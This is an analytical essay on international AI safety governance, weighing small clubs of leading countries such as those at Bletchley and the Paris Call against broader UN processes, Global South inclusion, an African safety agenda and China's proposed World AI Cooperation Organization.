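The political scientist David Victor has made the best-known case for climate clubs. In *Should countries club together to tackle climate change?* (2015), he suggests five to twelve members, based on experience with the G8 and G20, and expects successful clubs to grow. He grants that the UN brought legitimacy to climate talks, but says it also gave governments an excuse to do nothing.

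Advanced AI may suit this approach better than climate change does. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, write that global public goods come most easily from one dominant country or a small group. No such group could solve the climate problem, because even China and the United States together produced only about a third of net emissions. Far fewer countries host leading AI companies than emit carbon. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, reasoned similarly when he defended inviting China to Bletchley, saying that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023).

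However, the number of countries that matter may grow. Adan, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, presents the argument for exclusive forums fairly but rejects it, partly because AI capabilities spread as development gets cheaper and knowledge circulates. For some dangers, one country's failure to regulate is enough to defeat everyone else's rules. Her example is a design tool useful for making biological weapons. It needs comparatively little computing power, and anyone could download it once a single country allowed its publication. Some governments may also choose to develop frontier AI. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) promotes a plan, co-written by Yoshua Bengio, for mid-sized economies to build advanced models together.

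Naím proposes starting with a small group of countries and letting others join later. The GATT, the postwar trade agreement, began with 23 countries and grew into an organisation of 161. Adan mentions a more recent case, a global minimum tax that began in the OECD and G20 and spread to more than 130 countries. But she also points to two agreements led by rich countries, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, that seem to have faltered because the countries left out did not trust them.

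Falkner argues that the GATT grew because members got access to one another's markets and outsiders did not. Climate clubs have had much less to offer, and he doubts that they can win over reluctant powers. An AI club could offer early warnings, test methods and evaluation results, but it could not easily reserve such protection for members if it claims authority because it protects everyone. If its members learned that a new model could break into a common type of hospital software, withholding the warning from Ghana would give Ghana a reason to join but leave Ghanaian patients exposed in the meantime.

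### Bletchley and the Paris Call

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including China, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. On the summit's second day, a smaller group that excluded China met leading companies to discuss testing. Clifford told MPs that the organisers had always planned this "like-mindeds-only" session. He said that testing is intrusive and suits countries with aligned values and a history of security cooperation. Chinese and Western AI companies also served separate markets.

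Three years later, on 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed at first, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The call stayed open to others. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, lists nine countries, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added, and nine companies, with the Japanese developer Sakana AI no longer included.

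| Agreement | Governments | US | China | Companies | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | None | Build a shared understanding of the risks |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | 10 | Collaborate on testing the next generation of models |
| Paris Call, 2026 (first list) | 6 countries | No | No | 10 | Create a common evaluation framework and share incident reports |

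Bletchley fits the theory fairly well. The large group agreed on generalities, and Clifford admitted that the declaration had to stay "relatively high-level". The smaller group got further, as its members backed tests before and after release and planned to work towards shared methods in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The drawback was that this group left out China, which Clifford called the second-biggest power in the technology on most measures.

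The Paris Call is small but does not meet Naím's condition, because several of the most important players are missing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google, Meta and the United States did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussions. In Falkner's terms, it is a coalition of the willing, which can deepen cooperation among its members but has little influence over non-members.

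Its defenders can point to the companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, argues that a few companies make many of the important decisions, including what to build and when to release it. If he is right, OpenAI's signature may matter more than most governments'. But the developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text contains no deadlines. Stanciuc notes that it also has no shared risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak.

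Falkner describes a similar outcome at the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009. After two weeks of deadlock among all the parties, a few leaders produced an accord at the last moment, largely by avoiding who would cut emissions by how much. Negotiating in a small group can make agreement easier to reach, but it cannot make countries willing to accept sacrifices.

### Speed

Dowden told the UN in September 2023 that "in AI time, years are days even hours." Clifford gave MPs a more concrete reason for acting quickly. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, when it had no serious competitor, and he expected commercial pressure to shorten such delays. A treaty that took five years to negotiate would cover models no longer in use. The organisers kept Bletchley to about 100 people so that it would stay focused, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about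 100 attendees'* (2023).

Small groups meet quickly, but their record on decisions is weaker. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* describes a polite but fundamental disagreement at Bletchley over what the problem was. The governments in the testing session there planned to develop shared methods and standards. In November 2026 the signatories of the Paris Call, including some of those governments, were still promising to establish a common evaluation framework. The International Network had finished its first shared guidance for outside evaluators by then, but progress over those three years was slow for a field in which models change every few months.

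A defender could say, probably correctly, that a conference of 190 countries would have been slower still. Politics also intervened when, as Chesterman recalls, the 2025 summit replaced "safety" with "action". Including more countries would not have prevented that change.

The argument from speed also depends much more on how many people take part than on where they come from. Twelve experts from twelve regions can hold a meeting as easily as twelve from California and London. The UN Scientific Panel, whose co-chairs come from different continents, published its preliminary report four months after it first met. Writing a report is easier than agreeing on limits, and the panel first met about seven months after the UN created it. Even so, the example makes it hard to argue that speed requires geographic concentration. People with very different interests may take longer to agree, but that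 is a reason to choose members who can compromise, and such people live in many countries.

### Authority from results

If evaluators stop someone from using AI to make a pandemic virus, a farmer in northern Ghana benefits as much as a banker in London. This argument from output legitimacy, which judges governance by its results, is the most ambitious part of the case. British ministers made a similar claim when they told Parliament that the countries at Bletchley had agreed to act "in the interest of all humanity" (UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023)).

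However, benefiting people does not by itself give a group the right to decide for them. A neighbour who repairs someone's roof without asking does not gain a say in how they run the house. *Debating "Minilateralism"* (Opinio Juris, 2009) criticised the debate over Naím's proposal early on for all but ignoring such normative and legal questions. One reply is that institutes that only advise need less authority than a government does. Another is that when the danger is grave and no better institution exists, people have reason to accept the one that works.

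Both replies hold only if outsiders can tell whether the evaluators reduce the risk. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year without evaluators and 1% with them. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 82% without evaluators and 90% with them. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that evaluators halve the risk or do nothing should, after ten such years, be only about 53% confident that they help. Reaching 90% confidence would take more than two centuries without a catastrophe.

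Defenders therefore need evidence that arrives sooner. Once a developer has fixed a fault that an institute found, outsiders could in principle try the attack on the old version and confirm that it worked. They could also count the faults that evaluators missed. If an institute found 30 serious faults in a model and other people later found ten more, the institute missed at least a quarter of the total. The Paris Call's signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which would make such counts easier. But the most alarming results, such as those on biological weapons, would stay secret, and the claim to have prevented a catastrophe depends mostly on those results.

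Success against catastrophes would also justify authority only over catastrophes, and not over how often a chatbot in a Ghanaian clinic may be wrong.

Falkner's idea of special duties is a partial remedy. In 2023 the governments in the testing session said they would plan to share evaluation results, where safe, with other countries where a model would be used. If Ghana regularly received such results, its ministry would have better evidence than the institute's reputation.

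### Findings that would weaken the case

The rapid spread of dangerous capabilities would weaken the case for a small group the most. If developers outside the group could match a frontier model's ability to help with weapons or hacking within a few months, an agreement among today's leaders would provide only a short delay. The rapid spread would also weaken the group's claim that its results justify its authority, because the group could no longer prevent the catastrophes in question. A gap of several years would support the case for a small group, at least while the gap lasted.

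Researchers could test the value of clustering by giving teams of evaluators in Nairobi, Bengaluru and London the same model, computing power and time, and having independent judges score the faults each team found. If the teams outside the hubs did as well as the London team, or found serious dangers it missed, distance from the hubs would matter less than access to models. Only governments could run such a comparison for the classified part of the work.

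Evidence about speed would matter less, since a small group can draw its members from anywhere. A poor record of results would be more serious, because good results are supposed to make up for leaving most countries out. The small group would lose that justification if models the institutes had cleared went on to cause grave harm of the kind they had tested for.

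## The case for bringing more countries into existing institutions

Many critics of the small group agree that someone must test frontier models and warn others about dangers, but they want many more countries involved in the summits, networks and panels that do this work. Adan set out their main arguments on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Podar, Baffour and colleagues, members of the youth advocacy group Encode in nine countries, added others in the paper *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* before the Paris summit of February 2025.

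### Guterres's call for a global framework

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed this view on 23 November 2026 at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

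The UN Secretary-General told the Security Council that two existing UN bodies could help with AI governance, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that first met in July 2026, gives every country a voice, and that the UN Scientific Panel gives them all the same evidence.

Governments are more interested in AI risk than they used to be. At the General Assembly's main week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). But Guterres's call for talks on a global AI safety framework is not binding, and his successor will have to pursue it because he leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)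 notes.

### How many countries take part

In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven major AI governance initiatives. Only seven of the UN's 193 member states had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Chesterman, who was the advisory body's principal researcher, points out that the seven states were the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies. One of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no other country could have joined all seven.

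The 118 countries that took part in none of the initiatives the UN counted are better evidence of exclusion, but that number also depends on which initiatives were counted. UNESCO, which has 194 member states, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 (Okolo and Raji, 2026, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*). If the UN had included that recommendation, hardly any country would have been absent from all the initiatives.

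The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, also reports that only six of 40 countries had signed all five key international declarations and initiatives on AI safety. This figure comes from the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which a team in Beijing under the computer scientist Yi Zeng built to compare countries' readiness. One of its six parts measures international participation through ten items from 2023 and 2024. Five of them concern governments:

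- the Bletchley Declaration
- the ministerial statement from the 2024 summit in Seoul
- two texts on military AI, from 2023 and 2024
- the first meeting of the International Network

The other five cover companies, academics and civil society.

The six countries with all five government items are the United States, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. However, attending a meeting is not the same as signing a declaration, and the index credits only eight of the 40 countries with attending the network's first meeting. No more than eight could therefore have had a full score. Regrouping the index's own data gives very different impressions:

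| What counts as taking part | Countries out of 40 |
|---|---|
| All five items | 6 |
| The four texts, without the network meeting | 8 |
| Both civilian texts (Bletchley and Seoul) | 20 |
| At least one of the five items | 25 |

Nine of the 15 countries with none of the items are European, including Denmark, Norway and Sweden, so the group is not mostly poor. Seven of those nine belong to the EU, which signed at Bletchley as a bloc. India, Indonesia and Chile signed both civilian texts. But South Africa is the only African country in the sample, so the index omits Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which signed at Bletchley, and about fifty African countries that did not.

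Middle powers also seem fairly well connected to existing institutions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers twenty places, including India, Kenya and Peru, and finds that 14 belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a body linked to the OECD. Its researchers considered international participation when checking their sample, which probably raises the number. The countries missing from these institutions are mainly small or poor, and "the Global South" is too broad a label for them.

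### The practical arguments

Adan argues that today's leading countries will eventually need others because AI capabilities will spread. Those other countries could join an agreement later, as happened with the GATT, but by then the founders may have settled on features and framings that newcomers find hard to accept. For example, an agreement that treats the spread of AI mainly as a proliferation danger could look like an attempt to hold back poorer economies. This concern is more convincing for basic definitions and aims, which are hard to change later, than for test methods that evaluators revise every few months.

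Exclusion could also encourage rival coalitions. In 2023 Adan pointed to China's Belt and Road investment programme and to a new AI study group in BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies. BRICS leaders have since issued their own statement on AI governance, and China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Adan was right that alternatives would appear, but exclusion may not be the reason, since China signed the Bletchley Declaration and still proposed its own organisation. Separate bodies also do not always lead to separate rules. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the experts in CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, as motivated to build common international standards.

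Including more countries would also bring in more expertise. Adan mentions the people who gather and label data for AI systems, many of whom work in the Global South, and officials who have dealt with problems that are rare in rich countries. Podar and colleagues give the example of M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money service. It lifted an estimated 194,000 households out of poverty, but also exposed users to new kinds of fraud and opaque pricing. A Kenyan regulator who has dealt with those problems might know what to look for when AI agents begin to handle payments.

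Encode's main addition is regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between countries' rules. Podar and colleagues offer two historical parallels. In the 1980s and 1990s, companies shipped toxic waste to poorer countries with weak environmental laws, until governments agreed on the Basel Convention to control the trade. In 2008, contaminated milk products from China harmed more than 300,000 children, and 24 countries imposed bans. The waste mainly harmed people in the countries with weak rules, but the milk case shows that weak rules in one country can also endanger people elsewhere.

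The waste case is a good parallel for deployment risk. A company that cannot sell a poorly tested diagnostic tool in Europe might sell it in Ghana. The milk case would apply if a frontier developer moved abroad to avoid testing, but such a developer needs huge data centres and scarce staff, which most countries with weak rules lack. The permissive country could also be the United States, and recruiting Ghana and Peru would not address that. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that Vice President JD Vance used the summit to attack countries that sought to impose burdensome rules.

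Guterres said in July 2026 that when countries agree on how to test AI systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology" (UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*). That requires countries to enforce what they sign. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

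### The moral argument

Adan also thinks leaving most of the world out is wrong in itself. A company in one country can release a system that affects jobs, elections and health care everywhere, so people elsewhere should have a say in the rules. Podar and colleagues use the slogan "nothing about us without us" and put the Global South's share of the world's population at 88%. Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, described AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent".

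The case rests on what political theorists call the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. The principle needs some limit, because a shopkeeper has no right to decide whether a competitor opens across the street, even though the decision affects the shopkeeper's business. It is more persuasive when the possible harm is serious and people cannot avoid it, as with an engineered pandemic or a government benefits system that runs on foreign AI.

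The practical arguments give powerful countries a reason to include others only when doing so benefits the powerful countries. Tuvalu, a Pacific state with about 10,000 people, is unlikely to build a frontier model, lead a rival coalition or attract AI companies. Its absence hardly matters on practical grounds, but a catastrophe would affect its people as much as anyone else.

### Who should take part, and when

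The arguments therefore lead to different guest lists and different timetables:

| Argument | Who should take part | When |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities will spread | Countries likely to host developers or dangerous tools | Before the basic terms become hard to change |
| Exclusion invites rivals | Countries with the means to build or join an alternative | Before they commit to it |
| More countries bring expertise | People with relevant experience, whether or not they are officials | While evaluators design the tests |
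| Companies exploit weak rules | Countries where companies might move or sell, and their regulators | By the time the rules take effect |
| Exclusion is wrong in itself | Everyone at risk of serious harm, through some representative | From the choice of agenda onwards |

Inviting countries to sign a finished text might help close regulatory gaps, but it would not satisfy the moral argument for including them. Okolo and Raji insist that countries should help originate agreements instead of just observing or signing what others have drafted. Critics of expanding existing institutions doubt that membership changes much without control over the tests.

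Early involvement does not guarantee support, however. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, but none of them had signed it by July 2025, according to Okolo and Raji. By contrast, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which came out of a summit in Rwanda in April 2025. A nonbinding declaration is easier to endorse, so the comparison is weak evidence for the effect of African leadership alone.

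Podar and colleagues suggest three reasons countries miss AI summits: the hosts did not invite them, they lacked staff and money, or the agenda ignored their concerns. An invitation solves only the first problem. The Bridgetown participants addressed the second by proposing regional pools of the specialised chips that AI needs. Podar and colleagues address the third by proposing that summit organisers consult absent governments afterwards and let them suggest items for the next meeting. That could improve the next agenda, but it comes too late to influence the text already agreed.

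### Would a larger forum produce weaker texts?

Critics of large forums can point to the Paris summit. RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls the leaked draft of its statement vague and without firm commitments, and Britain refused to sign partly because the text lacked practical clarity. The UN's record is also modest. Chesterman recalls that when governments discussed AI at the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future, they had neither the will nor the money for an ambitious institution. According to GDN Online, the first Global Dialogue was never meant to produce a treaty.

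The number of countries does not seem to have weakened the Paris text. According to RUSI, the *Times* reported that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. A single powerful government can weaken a text in a forum of any size. Even the six broadly friendly countries that first signed the Paris Call in 2026 avoided deadlines.

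Large forums have sometimes produced demanding rules. Podar and colleagues cite aviation, where a UN agency with nearly universal membership sets detailed safety standards. The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and Chesterman considers it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. Every UN member has joined it, and developing countries got extra time to comply. The World Internet Conference similarly wants AI rules to vary with each country's level of development and technical capacity.

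Chesterman is more pessimistic about AI. Governments have struggled to act on climate change despite fairly clear scientific agreement, and he sees no such consensus on AI. He adds that major changes to global institutions have usually required a crisis. Broad membership cannot make up for the lack of consensus or a crisis. Podar and colleagues use the UN's 2018 migration compact to show why agreements need wide support. But nearly all UN members had taken part in that process, and several rich countries, including the United States, still rejected the result.

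A large forum could also leave the drafting to a smaller group, as the General Assembly did when it created the UN Scientific Panel. Guterres's one-year deadline is probably realistic for shared definitions, incident reports and some common test methods. Binding limits on frontier developers would need the consent of the United States and China, no matter how many other countries took part.

### Do governments speak for the people affected?

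The moral argument is about people, but most proposals for inclusion give seats to governments. Buchanan and Keohane warn that many governments abuse their own citizens, and a government that uses AI to monitor its critics might use its seat to keep surveillance off the list of risks. Even a fairly elected government can overlook some of its people. Ghana's delegation might press for better medical advice in English and Twi, a widely spoken language in the south, but forget Dagbani speakers in the north.

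Some governments represent their people poorly, which is a good reason to doubt that admitting every country would make an institution legitimate. But it is a weak argument for keeping the present membership. Dagbani speakers in Ghana, for example, have even less influence over the British or American government than over their own. Existing members also include governments with poor human rights records, so any test of democratic credentials would have to apply to them as well.

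Institutions could also reach more countries by including people who do not represent a government. The *Global Index for AI Safety* records support for the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which individual scientists and public figures signed, in ten of the 15 countries with no government participation. South Africa is one of the ten. However, these signatories speak only for themselves, and many civil society groups depend on foreign donors and do not answer to voters.

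A mixed arrangement could give each group the work it is best suited to. Governments would negotiate obligations, since only they can bind their countries. Independent experts would help design the tests. Patients, workers and speakers of neglected languages could report harms and challenge findings directly. For example, a Dagbani-speaking nurse could report a dangerous AI answer to the evaluators without first persuading officials in Accra to raise it.

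## The case for redefining safety and building separate institutions

Some critics want a broader definition of AI safety and separate institutions to apply it. They argue that a few rich countries and companies settled what AI safety means before most governments joined the discussion, so newcomers to the existing institutions can influence how evaluators test for dangers but not which dangers count. For example, if a nurse reports that an AI model gave a dangerous answer in Dagbani, the report helps only if the evaluators who receive it regard bad medical advice as a safety problem, and these critics doubt that they would.

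### Harm from models that pass their tests

Liz Orembo, of the think tank Research ICT Africa, makes this case in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). She accepts that deception, cyberattacks and biological weapons deserve serious attention, but argues that a model can pass every test for them and still do harm, because risk also depends on the organisations that use it and the society around them. Her examples include credit-scoring software that shuts informal workers out of loans, and automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal. She also cites the UN Scientific Panel's finding that machines have translated antibiotics as insecticides.

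Orembo adds that many proposals for AI safety assume that working institutions exist. A transparency report protects people only if a regulator, court or journalist acts on it. Suppose the same lending software wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten in two countries. In one, a rejected applicant can demand her records, complain to a regulator and sue. In the other, a market trader has no payslips to prove the mistake and no regulator to hear her complaint, so the mistake goes uncorrected.

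Orembo was responding to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. Its safety session dealt mainly with making national frameworks compatible and left little room to discuss what safety is. By her account, a delegate from Pakistan said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. A South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that concentrated AI infrastructure leads to concentrated evidence about AI's risks.

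More seats on standards committees would partly meet Pakistan's objection but do little about Costa Rica's, because a delegate with a vote would still lack the computers and model access needed to gather evidence. Not all governments in the Global South came to Geneva as critics. India's minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told the meeting that his country remained committed to safe, secure, trustworthy and inclusive AI, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

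### Participation without power

Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, describes a "paradox of participation", in which institutions include more people from disadvantaged groups but the harm to those groups continues. This happens when newcomers get seats while established members keep control of the money, the agenda and the decisions. If the International Network admitted ten African countries but its present members still chose which risks to study and paid for the computing, its work might hardly change, even though its membership would look balanced.

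Png sees three roles for people from the Global South: challenging exclusionary institutions, contributing expertise on how risks appear locally, and offering alternative forms of governance. Only the last clearly calls for new institutions. She also rejects the idea that poorer countries have merely received rules made elsewhere, citing research showing that they helped shape global norms after the Second World War. That history gives reformers some reason to keep working within existing institutions.

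*Decolonial AI* (2020), an earlier paper Png wrote with Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac of the AI company DeepMind, offers an explanation for the paradox. It applies the concept of coloniality, meaning power relations that outlasted colonial rule, to the AI industry. For example, companies in rich countries rely on cheap data-labelling work in poorer ones and sometimes try out systems there first. The paper cites the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which developed its tools in Kenyan and Nigerian elections, where data protection was weaker. Safety tests of the finished model would miss such harm, because it happens during development.

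The three researchers want developers to learn from affected communities instead of only instructing them. Their critique explains why some harms fall where they do, but it is less helpful for choosing a remedy. Local companies and governments also have reason to exploit weak data protection, so moving control from London to Nairobi would not by itself protect Kenyan voters.

### Systems already in use

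Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that the new AI safety institutes examine frontier models but have no mandate to monitor systems already in use or to measure how those systems affect the people they score. Rich countries have the same gap, but they also have other layers of scrutiny, while most of the Global South has few.

The two researchers work with Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. They found fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments, published over ten years, of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Latin American governments alone have 234 documented algorithms.

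In one audit, Eticas examined a Latin American government's system that used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children and predict which were at risk. The auditors found that the system in practice detected poverty, and that it often scored children from groups missing from its training data. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but it never became public. Tests for deception or weapons knowledge would not have revealed these faults.

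Galdon Clavell and Magaard also found accuracy claims that no longer held once auditors accounted for how common the predicted problem was. Suppose a diagnostic tool catches 90% of patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. In a specialist hospital where 30% of patients have the disease, about 79% of its alerts are correct. In a village clinic where 3% have it, only about 22% of the same tool's alerts are correct.

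The claim about mandates is too sweeping for the EU's AI Office, which is also a regulator. It fits the advisory institutes better.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame the shortage of audits more on a lack of funding than on a lack of skill. Development banks and foundations pay for many of the systems, so they could insist on an independent evaluation. Eticas would probably gain work from such a rule, though that doesn't make it a bad idea. Auditors also need access, which Amnesty International could not get when it tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana. Funders could also require access, but only for projects that need their money.

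### The African agenda

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, turn the critique into a plan with five parts:

- a policy approach that puts first the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic harms
- an African AI Safety Institute
- public education about AI
- an early warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
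- an annual forum on AI safety and security at the level of the African Union

Only 11 of the 41 African countries (26.8%) in the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The bar was low, since activity by either the government or private groups was enough. Only Kenya had government policies, government action and private initiatives. The index leaves out about a quarter of the continent's countries and is now two years old, so the current figure could be quite different.

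The institute still seems to be only a proposal. No African country had a dedicated one when the agenda came out, and in July 2026 Orembo was calling for a regional institute under the African Union. She thinks it is unrealistic for each of the continent's 54 countries to build its own and wants them to pool their experts instead. Kenya has made a start by joining the International Network and setting up a supervised scheme for trying out new AI applications.

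An African institute need not be expensive by the standards of AI investment. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of the existing institutes at $10 million. In 2025 the Africa Declaration announced a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. A thousandth of that would match the combined budget of six average institutes, though the fund may not raise the full amount announced.

Computing power is a bigger obstacle. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and Segun and colleagues acknowledge that this makes complex evaluations of frontier models difficult for African groups. An African institute could choose its own tests from the first day, which would give it design authority, but it would still depend on foreign companies for early access to frontier models and the machines to study them. Checking a medical translation tool in Hausa takes far less computing power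 than those evaluations, so deployment risk is the more realistic place to begin.

Independence from African governments matters as well. Segun and colleagues worry about police use of facial recognition in Uganda, where activists point to the government's poor record on human rights. An institute that answered to the African Union would sometimes have to criticise the governments that control it. Orembo wants civil society groups to be integral to any regional body, partly because they often notice harm before official reporting systems record it. If these groups had the right to publish, their involvement would make it harder for governments to suppress a finding.

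### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has moved faster. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai, where it will be based. President Xi Jinping presented the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

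WAICO had 38 founding members by August 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* names the first 37. (SESEC is a European project that follows standards policy in China.)

| Region | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | 16 | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | 13 | Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, South Africa |
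| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica |
| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that WAICO's treaty covers only civilian AI. The organization's purposes include widening access to AI and acting jointly on risks. Its functions include training, aligning national rules and technical standards, and matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it. Magliveras does not list model testing among these functions. WAICO therefore looks more like a development agency with an interest in safety than a safety institute.

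Its council decides by consensus where possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting, with at least two-thirds of all members attending. If all 38 countries joined, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could pass a decision. China has no veto under these rules. But the treaty takes effect after only three ratifications, so a very small group could make the early decisions. In November 2026, China became the first country to ratify, as Cao and Sun reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

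India did not sign, although Brazil, Russia and South Africa, its long-standing partners in BRICS, all did. The government's reasons are unclear. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), a commentary in the Indian magazine The Week, suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignments, but this is a guess. In 2025, before a regional summit in China, Indian officials had signalled that they were willing to endorse a statement welcoming the organisation without committing India to join, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body*.

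India may also have less to gain than smaller countries from joining a Chinese-led body. It launched its own AI safety institute in January 2025 (Okolo, 2025, *A new writing series*) and hosted the AI Impact Summit in 2026. Joining would add little to its influence and could complicate its relations with Washington.

### Can a broad definition work?

Segun and colleagues define safety in terms of significant threats to humanity and the environment. Their list of risks includes election deepfakes, terrorist propaganda, job losses, electronic waste and data centres' water use. An institute with a few dozen staff could not investigate all of these. Under a definition this broad, a government can also work on only the easy problems and still claim to have a safety policy.

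The changing focus of AI summits is weak evidence that attention to deployment risk crowds out attention to catastrophes. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes a shift in international attention from safety to diffusion, meaning the spread of AI, partly because countries fear being left out. But a summit about diffusion can neglect deployment risks, such as faulty lending software, as easily as catastrophic ones, such as biological weapons.

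A broad field can still give its members narrow jobs. Drug regulators require trials before a medicine goes on sale and collect reports of side effects afterwards, with different specialists for each task. AI evaluators could divide their work similarly if each harm had a test that a system could fail. They could test whether a system translates dosage instructions correctly in 99 of 100 cases, but they could not score it against a principle as general as "AI should not increase inequality." Okolo, who wants safety research to move beyond Western assumptions, makes some equally concrete suggestions, such as testing models on West African and Brazilian school exams.

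The proposed change is also smaller than the word "redefining" implies. Segun and colleagues sort Africa's risks under the 2025 International AI Safety Report's three headings of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They disagree with the hubs mainly about priorities and who should set them.

If, as Orembo argues, harm persists because courts are slow and regulators weak, better AI evaluation will not remove the cause. An institute could advise a ministry not to automate welfare decisions until people can appeal them, but parliament and the justice ministry would have to create a working appeals system. That system might prevent more harm than any test of the software.

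### Would separate bodies fragment oversight?

Separate institutions would compete for the same few experts, and companies could quote whichever evaluator was more lenient. But a second evaluator can catch some faults that the first one misses. If two institutes each miss 30% of serious faults, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 9%. If the second institute repeats the first one's tests, they will still miss 30%. The benefit depends on the institutes using different methods and sharing what they find.

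Countries can belong to more than one body. Kenya, for example, takes part in both the International Network and WAICO. Joining WAICO does not affect members' cooperation with others, according to CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). Guterres attended the signing, and the treaty calls for convergence with the UN's work on AI.

The United States may be less accommodating. In August 2026 it was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). If the United States enforced such a rule, Kenya might have to choose between learning how the leading institutes test models and getting Chinese help with training and technology. Rivalry between the two powers would then fragment oversight more than the existence of a second organisation would.

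WAICO avoids conflict with other bodies partly by asking little of its members. CCTV News reported that joining would not place unnecessary limits on any country's AI development. This makes membership easy to accept, but a body that does not limit its members can do little to stop a dangerous system.

### Another great power

Pakistan and South Africa, which both complained in Geneva, joined WAICO. Costa Rica is not among the 37 members that SESEC names. Joining does not prove that a government prefers China's idea of safety, since free training and cheaper technology would be enough reason to join.

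Pakistan's complaint about a small group writing the standards could also apply to the Shanghai-based WAICO. Magliveras calls it a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. Png found observers similarly divided over China's earlier digital investments, which some called neocolonial and others a workable alternative to Western domination.

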